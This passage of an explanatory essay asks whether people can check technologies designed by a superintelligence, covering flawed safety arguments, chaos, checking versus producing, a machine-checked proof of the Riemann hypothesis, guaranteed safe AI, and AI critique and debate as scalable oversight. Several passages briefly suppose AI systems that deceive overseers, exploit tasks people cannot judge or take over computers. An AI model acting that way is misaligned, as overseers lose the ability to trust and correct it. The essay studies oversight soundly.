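People also have to recognise a failure to count it. By 1974, an enormous number of refrigerators had used CFCs without poisoning their owners or catching fire. This was strong evidence that poisonings and fires were very rare, but it wasn't evidence about damage to the ozone layer. Software flaws can also depend on scale. Ord and colleagues describe an error in a standard Java search routine that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

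Engineers can trust a new aircraft without making three million test flights because they understand why aircraft fail. They can test a wing beyond any load it will bear in flight and calculate much of the rest. Their confidence comes mainly from an argument that the aircraft is safe, which the test flights check. With a radically new technology, engineers have to rely more on such an argument but have less experience to support it.

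### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's figure assumes that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, which is the report's figure. The total is just over one in a million, roughly a thousand times that figure.

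A smaller figure in the report would barely change the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should treat dangerous experiments, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even with a figure that small, the same doubts about the argument would leave the total at one in a million.

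A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That range may be too high for a safety report on a possible catastrophe, because some retractions are for misconduct and such a report should get more attention than an ordinary paper. It may also be too low, because readers never notice some flaws, and many that they notice don't lead to a retraction.

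An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its calculations. If calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. Before physicists started a particle collider called RHIC, one analysis put the risk that it would produce a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, over a million times the 2 in a billion limit. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the analysis had wrongly relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, since nobody would have been around to observe its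 destruction. They repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny.

Ord and colleagues concede that a flaw could mean the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but they point out that when the figure is already one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also address the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. The risks don't cancel out for a microbe that people spread on every continent, because there is a plausible way for it to do great harm.

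The weakest part of the calculation is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. The result depends heavily on this number, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only 2 in a billion. A low value is reasonable for a small change to a familiar product, because most such changes are harmless whether or not anyone has a good argument for them. A low value is harder to justify for a powerful invention unlike anything people have used before.

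A second argument can reduce the risk if it doesn't depend on the first. In 2008 a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. It also argued that if they didn't, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that still exist. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Arguments from a system with a hidden gap would be less independent.

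### How far ahead anyone can predict

Even a sound theory does not always allow long-range forecasts. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially until the prediction is useless. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this limits what any intelligence can predict, however much computing power it has.

Suppose an error doubles every *d* days. If the measurements start with an error of δ, and a forecast is useless once its error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

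T = d × log₂(Δ/δ).

The horizon *T* therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision. If a forecast's error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 32 times its starting size, the forecast lasts five doublings (32 = 2⁵), or ten days.

| Precision of the measurements | How long the forecast is useful |
|---|---|
| Today's | 10 days |
| 10 times better | 17 days |
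| 1,000 times better | 30 days |
| 1,000,000 times better | 50 days |

A forecast for a year ahead would need measurements more than 10⁵³ times as precise. These figures understate the precision needed for real weather, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Even perfect instruments would not remove the limit, because quantum physics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can amplify.

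People often don't need to know exactly what will happen. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but the month's average rainfall is fairly predictable. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could predict such averages better than people can. They add that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably, and that others can settle into very different patterns depending on how they start. If a field's soil could end up with either of two lasting communities of microbes, a tiny difference at sowing might determine which one develops.

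Chaos had little to do with either historical failure. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere over several years, so scientists could predict their spread without tracking individual gusts of wind. Kunkle and Ristvet found that the wind forecast for Castle Bravo had been within the normal margin of error, although officials blamed a shift in the wind. People probably fail to foresee harm more often because they lack knowledge than because of chaos. Chaos matters mostly when harm depends on small, local events that then grow, as it can when a living organism spreads.

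### What a superintelligence could do better

A superintelligence could simulate a design in more detail than people can, invent better tests for it, and notice signs of harm sooner. The history of CFCs strongly supports this claim. By the 1930s chemists had studied how chlorine helps light break down ozone, and physicists knew that ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light. A system that had read all of this and routinely asked where every new chemical would end up could plausibly have suspected the danger forty years before people did. It could then have asked a laboratory to test the gas under ultraviolet light. People missed the danger largely because they hadn't searched for it, and a superintelligence could search much more widely than any team of chemists.

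Better tests would have helped with Castle Bravo. Soon after the explosion, researchers worked out how to map fallout by sampling seawater, and they used the method on a 13.5-megaton test two months later. If someone had thought of it in 1952, researchers might have known much more about where the missing 95 per cent of the debris went.

Greater intelligence can also make up for some missing theory. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactivity, a source of heat that was unknown at the time. But in 1895 John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, found a reason to doubt the estimate without knowing about radioactivity. He showed that the Earth could be far older if heat moved more easily through its interior than Kelvin had assumed.

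Some invented numbers illustrate how much this might reduce the risk from flawed arguments. Suppose that out of every 10,000 safety arguments, 2 fail because of errors in the theory, 5 because of errors in the model and 3 because of errors in the calculations. That makes 1 in 1,000 overall, as in the earlier example. If a superintelligence eliminated every calculation error and nine-tenths of the modelling errors, 2.5 in 10,000 would still fail. The total risk would fall from one in a million to about one in four million, which is still about 250 times the argument's own estimate of one in a billion.

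Missing data are harder to replace. Ord and colleagues note that for more than 30 years biologists believed humans had 48 chromosomes, when the number is 46. A system that knew biology only from papers published in 1950 would probably have made the same mistake. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that intelligence helps in choosing which idea to test but does not make the test itself faster.

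In Luuk's model, an agent picks a good idea deliberately with probability β and otherwise chooses at random. If a fraction *r* of the available ideas are good, the chance that its next test succeeds is β + (1 − β)r. If one idea in twenty is good, an ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 14.5 per cent of tests, and a superintelligence with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 90.5 per cent. If each test is a thirty-year field trial, run one after another, the researcher needs about 207 years on average to get a first success and the superintelligence about 33. Running twenty trials at once would greatly shorten the researcher's average wait, but nobody would have an answer in less than thirty years.

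Luuk's simulations show the same floor, but only because Luuk gave every test a fixed duration, so they illustrate the argument without being evidence for it. Bostrom holds that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that discoveries made by reasoning still need confirmation. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. The prediction was correct, which partly supports Bostrom, but physicists in 1964 could not have told by reasoning alone which of the ideas then under discussion were correct. Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception. Much software is a partial exception, because tests on a computer can take only seconds.

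A superintelligence might find faster substitutes for slow experiments. Some bacteria can go through more than two thousand generations a year in a laboratory, so researchers could see how the wheat bacterium evolves in a flask long before they could in a field. They would still have to compare the flask with the field over time to know whether the bacterium evolves similarly in both.

Luuk argues that slow experiments offer protection because they would keep a dangerous AI from developing new physical technologies overnight. But slow experiments protect people from honest error only if people wait for the results. Farmers would not have to wait for a thirty-year trial to finish, and if the bacterium raises yields in its first season, they will have a strong reason to use it before then.

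Noticing harm early is valuable if people can still reverse it, which is one argument for releasing a technology in stages. By the time anyone noticed the harm from CFCs, much of the damage was already unavoidable. CFC-12, one of the most common, lasts about a century on average, so about 60 per cent of what is in the air will still be there fifty years later. A living organism can be worse, because it multiplies after people stop releasing it. If a harmful microbe started in 1,000 fields and the number doubled every year, it would be in about a million fields after ten years. If a superintelligence spotted the problem after five years, people would still have 32,000 fields to clear, and they would need a way to remove the microbe from soil.

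## Can people check a design they could not have made?

If people could find a flaw by examining the design, they would not have to wait decades for the harm to appear. They might be able to do this even with a design they could never have invented, because judging work often takes less skill than doing it. But if the flaw comes from a hidden gap, a superintelligent designer has already missed it.

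### Is checking easier than producing?

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Timetabling is an example. A school that has to make 100 yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰⁰ possible timetables, or about 10³⁰, and no known method quickly finds a valid one in every case. But anyone with a finished timetable can check it against each rule. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for some NP problems, though nobody has proved it.

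Paul Christiano thinks checking is also much easier than producing in almost every field of research and engineering. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains their observations far more easily than they could have come up with the theory. A buyer can test a graphics chip by running programs on it, without knowing how to manufacture one.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, answers with a counterexample. It is easy to write a program that halts, or eventually finishes running, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. For example, a few lines of code can search the even numbers above 2 and stop when they find one that is not the sum of two primes. To know whether that program halts, someone would have to settle a question that has been open since Christian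 Goldbach raised it in 1742.

Critics replied that this compares writing one program of your own choice with checking any program. The program that prints one word is as easy to check as it is to write. If a question has a single right answer, checking an answer can't be much harder than producing one, because anyone who can work out the answer can check someone else's by working it out again. However, this doesn't help people check a superintelligence's designs, which they could not have worked out themselves.

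Christiano's reply is more useful to them. A checker can reject whatever it cannot confirm and ask for something else, such as a different program if it cannot tell whether the first one halts. The author can also supply evidence. It can take an extremely long time to discover that a 600-digit number is the product of two primes, but if the number's author provides the primes, a computer can confirm it almost at once. An aligned system would want to supply such evidence, and might choose a design that people could follow over a slightly better one that they could not. Its work should therefore be easier to check than that of a system trying to deceive people.

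But checkers can only reject work when they know they have failed to confirm it. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) points out that confusing work is not very risky, since a reviewer can ask for an explanation. The risk comes when the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something. The commenter expects such cases to be rare with a good reviewer, but they do happen. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, even though the proof was only a few pages long, its readers knew exactly what it was supposed to establish, and Kempe was not trying to fool anyone.

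It is also harder to confirm that a design is harmless than that it works. One successful demonstration can show that it works, but showing that it is harmless requires ruling out harm in every situation it will encounter. The claim that a design has a flaw resembles an NP problem, because anyone who finds the flaw can prove the claim by showing it. The claim that it has no flaw resembles a problem in the complementary class, co-NP, and most computer scientists believe that some true claims of this kind have no short proof. Christiano's examples are mostly about whether something works. AI systems might point out flaws for people to confirm, but fixing those flaws would not show that none were left.

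In *My AI Model Delta*, Wentworth argues that people are bad at checking even ordinary purchases. Anyone who thoroughly researched a random object at home, such as a keyboard, a carpet or a refrigerator, would usually find flaws that were worth paying to fix. Wentworth's explanation is that buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Wentworth says this could be tested but would be expensive to test, so it remains an impression. One commenter had the opposite experience, mostly finding clever features when learning more about popular products. But hidden merits are also evidence that buyers overlook important properties. For example, people who bought refrigerators that ran on chlorofluorocarbons could tell that the food was cold, but had no reason to ask whether the refrigerant damaged the ozone layer.

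### From proofs to field trials

How well people can check something varies enormously between fields. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model AI-driven discovery as a loop. A system generates candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the system retrains on what the verifier accepted. They illustrate the loop with three kinds of discovery:

| What the system is looking for | How people check it | How reliable the check is |
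|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematical proofs | A computer checks every step | Effectively perfect, relative to the formal statement |
| Molecules with a useful property | Laboratory tests or simulations | Accepts some bad candidates and rejects some good ones |
| New scientific hypotheses | Experiments that may take years or need new instruments | May confirm almost none of the most novel ones, even if they are true |

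In their model, rejecting good candidates only slows discovery down, whereas accepting bad ones corrupts the system's store of knowledge. This supports Christiano's advice to reject whatever is in doubt. But even a verifier that rarely accepts bad candidates can let in a large share of them when good ones are scarce. Let *M* be the share of a system's candidates that are both valid and new, and *U* the share that are invalid. The verifier accepts a valid candidate with probability *r* and an invalid one with probability *δ*. If repeated discoveries within a batch are rare, the invalid share of what it newly accepts is about

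δU / (rM + δU).

Suppose the verifier accepts 90 per cent of valid candidates and 1 per cent of invalid ones, and that the share of invalid candidates stays at 90 per cent. The other 10 per cent are valid, and are either new discoveries or repeats of old ones.

| Candidates that are valid and new | Invalid share of new acceptances | Value of δ that would keep this share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% |
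| 1% | 50% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.011% |

Avestimehr and colleagues call this the "contamination trap". The verifier is equally good in every row, but most of what it accepts in the last row is wrong, because the system has already made the easy discoveries. A test that works well for familiar inventions may therefore be far too weak for the most original ones. Retraining can make the problem worse, since a system trained on an invalid candidate may produce more like it.

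The model does not capture correlated errors or the time that verification takes, and hidden gaps make both important. If a laboratory test makes random mistakes, running it twice reduces a 1 per cent chance of accepting a bad candidate to 0.01 per cent. If the test always misses a certain kind of flaw, running it a hundred times won't reveal that flaw. For hypotheses that nobody can test soon, Avestimehr and colleagues consider guidance from human experts indispensable. Experts could direct the search towards more promising ideas, but if the decisive experiment takes thirty years, their opinions until then are forecasts and can't replace the result.

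### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Formal proofs show how well people can check work they do not understand. In November 2026 an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every complex number at which this function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below any given size can differ from the number mathematicians expect (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

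Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of computer code, with no paper for mathematicians to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. Someone checking ten pages a day would need about 68 years. Yet within a day of the release, experts were fully confident that the proof was correct.

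The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. A Lean proof must spell out the steps that an ordinary proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in, or cite a result that someone has already proved, often from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows.

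The kernel checks only whether each step of the proof follows from the ones before. If every step does, so does the conclusion, regardless of why the proof works or how anyone found it. Claude could have had any number of hidden gaps, in number theory or elsewhere, and the proof would still be correct, so people could be certain of the result without understanding the proof.

The computer could only establish that the code proved a particular formal statement. People still had to make sure that this was the right statement and that the checking program worked. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, had listed four questions to ask of such code eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

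1. *Does the formal statement match the real hypothesis?* It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody had written it to suit this proof.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained identical output.
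3. *Does it prove that statement and not some other?* The community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. They worked from an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

Individual mathematicians ran similar checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption having been slipped in. Sutherland also found that the Mathlib files it used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

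### What the computer could not check

Even a short formal statement can be wrong. Buzzard's example is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept it as a statement, but nobody will be able to prove it, so people would discover the mistake. A statement that was accidentally too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would correctly approve a proof of the wrong thing.

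Some statements depend on so many definitions that people struggle to check them. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions that give the statement its meaning are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most unusual groups on the list. The strongest evidence that the statement was right was that the system had managed to prove it. Formal code can also prove less than people assume. In October, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hasty reader could easily have taken the code as proof of the whole paper.

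The checking program can itself have flaws. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind of error that can make a checker accept a false proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, people reduced this risk by using checkers that different programmers had written in different languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

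Checking also takes equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make claims about the work until the code compiled, which it did on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him. The outside checker therefore depended on the producer's hardware, although anyone with a similar machine could repeat the test.

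People have taken longer to understand the Alpöge/Claude proof than to become certain that it is correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called mathematics' Nobel Prize, objected to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI could now solve important open problems, but described solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the main goal, conceptual understanding, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in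 Mathematics"* (2026), that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has always changed. Some human proofs were already too long for any one mathematician to absorb.

The medallists were defending the value of mathematics, not questioning whether the proofs were correct. But their point also matters for safety, because people who understand a design may notice effects that nobody asked about. A biologist who understood how the wheat bacterium worked might wonder whether its new genes could pass to other microbes. A certificate that it fixes nitrogen would not prompt that question. By contrast, people can rely on a theorem with a checked proof without understanding the proof, because only the statement has to be right.

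### Could people check a plan to save the world?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, thinks checking will fail where people need it most. In an essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky claims that no output of an AGI can both save the world and be something that humans can check first. Saving the world here means a "pivotal" action, one large enough to stop anybody else from building an AI that destroys it. Yudkowsky gives three reasons:

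- A powerful AI considers options that people would never think of.
- Its outputs act on a world that people only partly understand.
- If people cannot already do what the AI proposes, its plan must use facts they don't know, so they can't work out all the results.

Yudkowsky was mostly worried about an AI that might want to deceive people. But these reasons concern human knowledge, so they would apply to an honest system too.

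People can sometimes check a result they could not have produced, even if it uses ideas no human knew and is too long for anyone to follow. If a superintelligence produced such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people could check it because they could write down exactly what success meant. A pivotal action would be harder to check because it has to change the world for the better, which is harder to define exactly than the validity of a proof.

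Yudkowsky's example of a physical technology is an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could look at a correct design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they didn't know the physics. However, they could build one and feel the air. An aligned AI could also teach them the physics, perhaps starting with a hand pump that gets hot as it compresses air. They would then have good reason to trust that the machine cools air, but they still wouldn't know to ask what the refrigerant does if it leaks, and an AI with a gap in its knowledge of atmospheric chemistry wouldn't raise the subject.

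Yudkowsky's standard of understanding all of a plan's effects is also stricter than people need. Engineers can't predict every effect of a new bridge, but they can be confident that its collapse would not kill people in another country. People can accept a good deal of ignorance about a design with limited reach. A pivotal action has enormous reach by definition, so the claim is fairly convincing for such actions and much less so for ordinary inventions.

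Because the claim covers every possible output, a single exception would refute it. One plausible exception is software with a machine-checked proof that it is free of certain security flaws. If the world's computers ran on it, they would be much harder for a hostile AI to take over. People could check the proof in the same way as the Riemann proof, but they could not prove that securing computers would be enough to save the world. Whether or not the claim holds, people need to know how far they can check less ambitious technologies, such as a better crop or medicine, because these can still do great harm.

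### Writing down what safety means

A formal proof about a physical technology can establish something of this form:

In every situation that model *W* allows, design *D* has property *S*.

People want to know whether *D* will do serious harm in the real world. The proof settles this only if *W* includes every process that matters and *S* excludes every serious harm. No kernel can check either condition, because both are claims about the world. This difficulty hardly arises in number theory, where the zeta function is fully specified by its definition, but what we know about soil comes from measurements and theories that may be incomplete.

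For the wheat bacterium, *W* would have to describe how the organism grows in thousands of kinds of soil, how it evolves, which microbes it exchanges genes with, and what farmers do with leftover seed. *S* would have to state how much change to a soil community counts as harm. If *W* omits a route by which genes spread, the computer will still accept a proof that the bacterium stays in the fields.

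In the earlier invented example, 3 of every 10 flawed safety arguments failed because of calculation errors. A perfect proof would remove those 3 and leave the other 7, which have errors in their theory or model. It would not affect the separate risk that nobody thought to include some harm in the specification.

A very general *S*, such as "does nothing that people would regret", would avoid the need to list harms, but people might be unable to check a proof that a design satisfies it. Wentworth considers a similar case in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Suppose an AI presents a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for a buyer, judged by the buyer's own long-term values. The buyer can't check the proof because it must start from assumptions about those values, and the buyer doesn't know the values well enough to tell whether the assumptions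 are correct. Wentworth adds that even for ordinary software, stating exactly what you want in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the program.

This second complaint dates from 2024, and AI has since made formal work much faster. According to Hales, people needed about 20 work-years to formalise a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Anthropic's system generated its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI could presumably write long specifications just as quickly, but people may not find time to read them, as Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions show. An ecological specification would also be harder to judge than a list of groups, because experts disagree about the ecology itself.

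A more promising approach is to specify limits on what a technology can do. Suppose the bacterium cannot live without a nutrient that does not occur in nature, and farmers add this nutrient to their fields. If the bacterium always dies without it, people can end many kinds of harm, including some that nobody has thought of, by withholding the nutrient. They would have to establish one property instead of hundreds, and they could test it directly by putting billions of cells in a flask without the nutrient and looking for survivors. The safeguard could still fail if the bacterium evolved a way around it, or if its genes passed to a microbe that did not need the nutrient. It would also do nothing about harm that remained after the bacterium died.

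### Proteins designed by AI

Proteins are a good example of a physical design in which one property is much easier to check than another. Researchers already use AI to design new proteins, often intending each one to bind, or stick, to a chosen target molecule, which is how many medicines work. Avestimehr and colleagues count AI-driven protein research among the fields where people can check results, but only imperfectly.

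A model that designs binding proteins is useful even if most of its designs fail and nobody understands how it chose them, because researchers can test each protein and discard the failures. Suppose 20 per cent of the designs bind, and a test passes 90 per cent of the proteins that bind and 1 per cent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 designs, 200 bind and 180 of these pass, along with about 8 of the 800 that don't bind, so roughly 4 per cent of the accepted proteins don't bind. If the test's errors are random, testing the accepted proteins again would leave about 162 that bind and, on average, fewer than 0.1 that don't.

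A protein that binds to its target may still cause harm by binding to something else in the body or by provoking an immune reaction after months of treatment. Researchers can test for known side effects and screen the protein against many other human proteins in the laboratory, but some harms appear only in patients, and only after years. If 1 in 10 of the proteins that bind would cause such a harm, repeating the binding test would not reveal which ones.

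People can verify some properties of a design they could not have made and still know very little about others. A computer can confirm that a simulation program follows its equations, and a laboratory can confirm that a designed protein binds to its target, but people would have to wait to learn what twenty years of treatment with that protein does. A strong result on one property does not establish the others, but people might treat it as if it did, especially if the system that designed the protein had a long record of success in binding tests.

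Medicine copes with this partly by testing a drug in a few volunteers, then in larger trials, and then monitoring it after approval. Patients can also stop taking a drug that turns out to be harmful. These safeguards work much less well for an organism that spreads by itself.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A group of researchers has proposed using formal proof to make AI itself safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe an approach with three parts:

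- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a proof that the chance of a certain accident is below one in a million. People could use the same three parts to check a new technology instead of an AI system.

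The verifier used to look like the weakest part because formal proofs were so laborious. The results of 2026 have largely answered that objection, at least for statements people can write down in mathematics. AI can now produce enormous proofs that people can check without trusting the AI. The main obstacles are now the world model and the specification, and proofs about prime numbers don't show that people can get these right for soil or the human body.

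A hidden gap could enter through either one. People would probably ask an AI to help write the world model, since nobody could describe a whole ecosystem by hand. If the same system designed the bacterium and wrote the soil model, missing some route by which microbes exchange genes would affect both. Without any deception, the system would then prove that the bacterium was safe in a world without that route, and every independent proof-checking kernel would accept the proof.

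Supporters can reply that the world model could include every theory that fits the evidence, instead of just one, and the verifier could approve only designs that are safe under all of them. This would protect people from choosing wrongly between known theories, but not from a process that appears in none of them. If the set of theories were broad enough to allow for almost anything, no useful design would pass. People could also compare the model's predictions with measurements after release and stop using the design if they diverged, but this helps only if the divergence shows up before the harm becomes irreversible.

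The approach best suits systems that people can isolate and measure. A power grid controller is a good example because engineers know the equations, can monitor every line, and can list the failures they want to prevent. The approach might have caught the overloaded transmission line in Shah and colleagues' example of an honest mistake, if the world model had recorded which lines needed maintenance.

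For a technology released into the open environment, the written assumptions may be more useful than the proof. If soil ecologists could read the system's world model, they would see what the system had assumed about soil. They could point out any missing process they knew of, and a laboratory could test the more doubtful assumptions one at a time. This would reveal some hidden gaps, but it would miss any process that the ecologists had not discovered either.

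## Can other AI systems do the checking?

Ecologists could not read a soil model millions of lines long, but other AI systems could read all of it and show them the doubtful parts. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Much of their research prepares for systems that might deceive their overseers. Honest systems would make the job easier, because an aligned designer would explain its reasoning and admit its doubts, and an aligned critic would report every flaw it found. But they could still miss a flaw if none of them had the knowledge needed to recognize it.

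### Critique

In the simplest method, one AI points to a possible flaw in another's work and a person decides whether the flaw is real. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a large program written by a language model. People are bad at finding bugs, but if an assistant tells them which line goes wrong and on what input, they can check that case instead of searching the whole program.

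Leike would extend this in levels:

1. People judge some tasks without help, and developers use those judgements to train an assistant.
2. People judge harder tasks with that assistant's help, and developers use the results to train a better assistant.
3. The better assistant helps people judge tasks that are harder still, and so on.

For example, if it takes a complicated test to demonstrate a bug, people may need a second assistant to look for mistakes in the test. Leike thinks a central difficulty is knowing which level a task belongs to, and so when to trust the assistant. Part of the worry is that a system might exploit tasks people can't judge. An honest assistant wouldn't do this, but if it had a hidden gap, it could still pass its mistakes up to the next level. Leike also acknowledges that an assistant might not find every bug.

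Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured how much work AI critique can save human reviewers. They wanted a filter that removes as many wrong solutions as possible but discards very few correct ones. Their filter has three steps:

1. A model divides a solution into parts and looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part.
2. A validator takes each proposed error separately and judges, 16 times over, whether it is real and serious enough to make the solution invalid.
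3. The filter rejects the solution if enough of those judgements confirm any one error.

The researchers tested this on mathematical solutions already known to be right or wrong. They deliberately chose fairly weak models that could not reliably solve the problems. For comparison, they had the same model judge each whole solution 16 times and treated the judgements as votes. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method caught when it could discard at most 5 per cent of the correct ones.

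| Test | Voting on whole solutions | Separate search and validation | The same, with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition problems) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Separating the search from the validation cut the number of wrong solutions people would have to review by an average of 46 per cent, or 57 per cent with the trained validator. But 42 per cent of the wrong research-level solutions still got past the untrained filter.

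People checking a dangerous technology would probably accept losing more good designs to stop more bad ones. That would have helped very little in this experiment. Allowing the filter to discard 10 per cent of correct research-level solutions instead of 5 per cent raised the share of wrong ones it caught from 58 to 61 per cent. On Hard2Verify, training the validator did not help because it was already confirming about as many real errors as the search had found. Better validation could not reveal the errors that the search had missed.

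Searching differently can find errors that repeating the same review would miss. With stronger models, the method found a mistake in a number theory paper that human reviewers and twelve rounds of AI review had not caught. It also found real mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues examined, although the papers' main conclusions still held.

### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large change to a program. One AI, the critic, claims that a function gives the wrong result. The other AI, which wrote the change, defends the function by tracing through it, and the critic replies that one step relies on a software library that behaves differently.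 The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the program uses another version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by checking the version number.

Debate has helped human judges more reliably than AI ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Questioning a single AI that argued for one answer did not improve accuracy.

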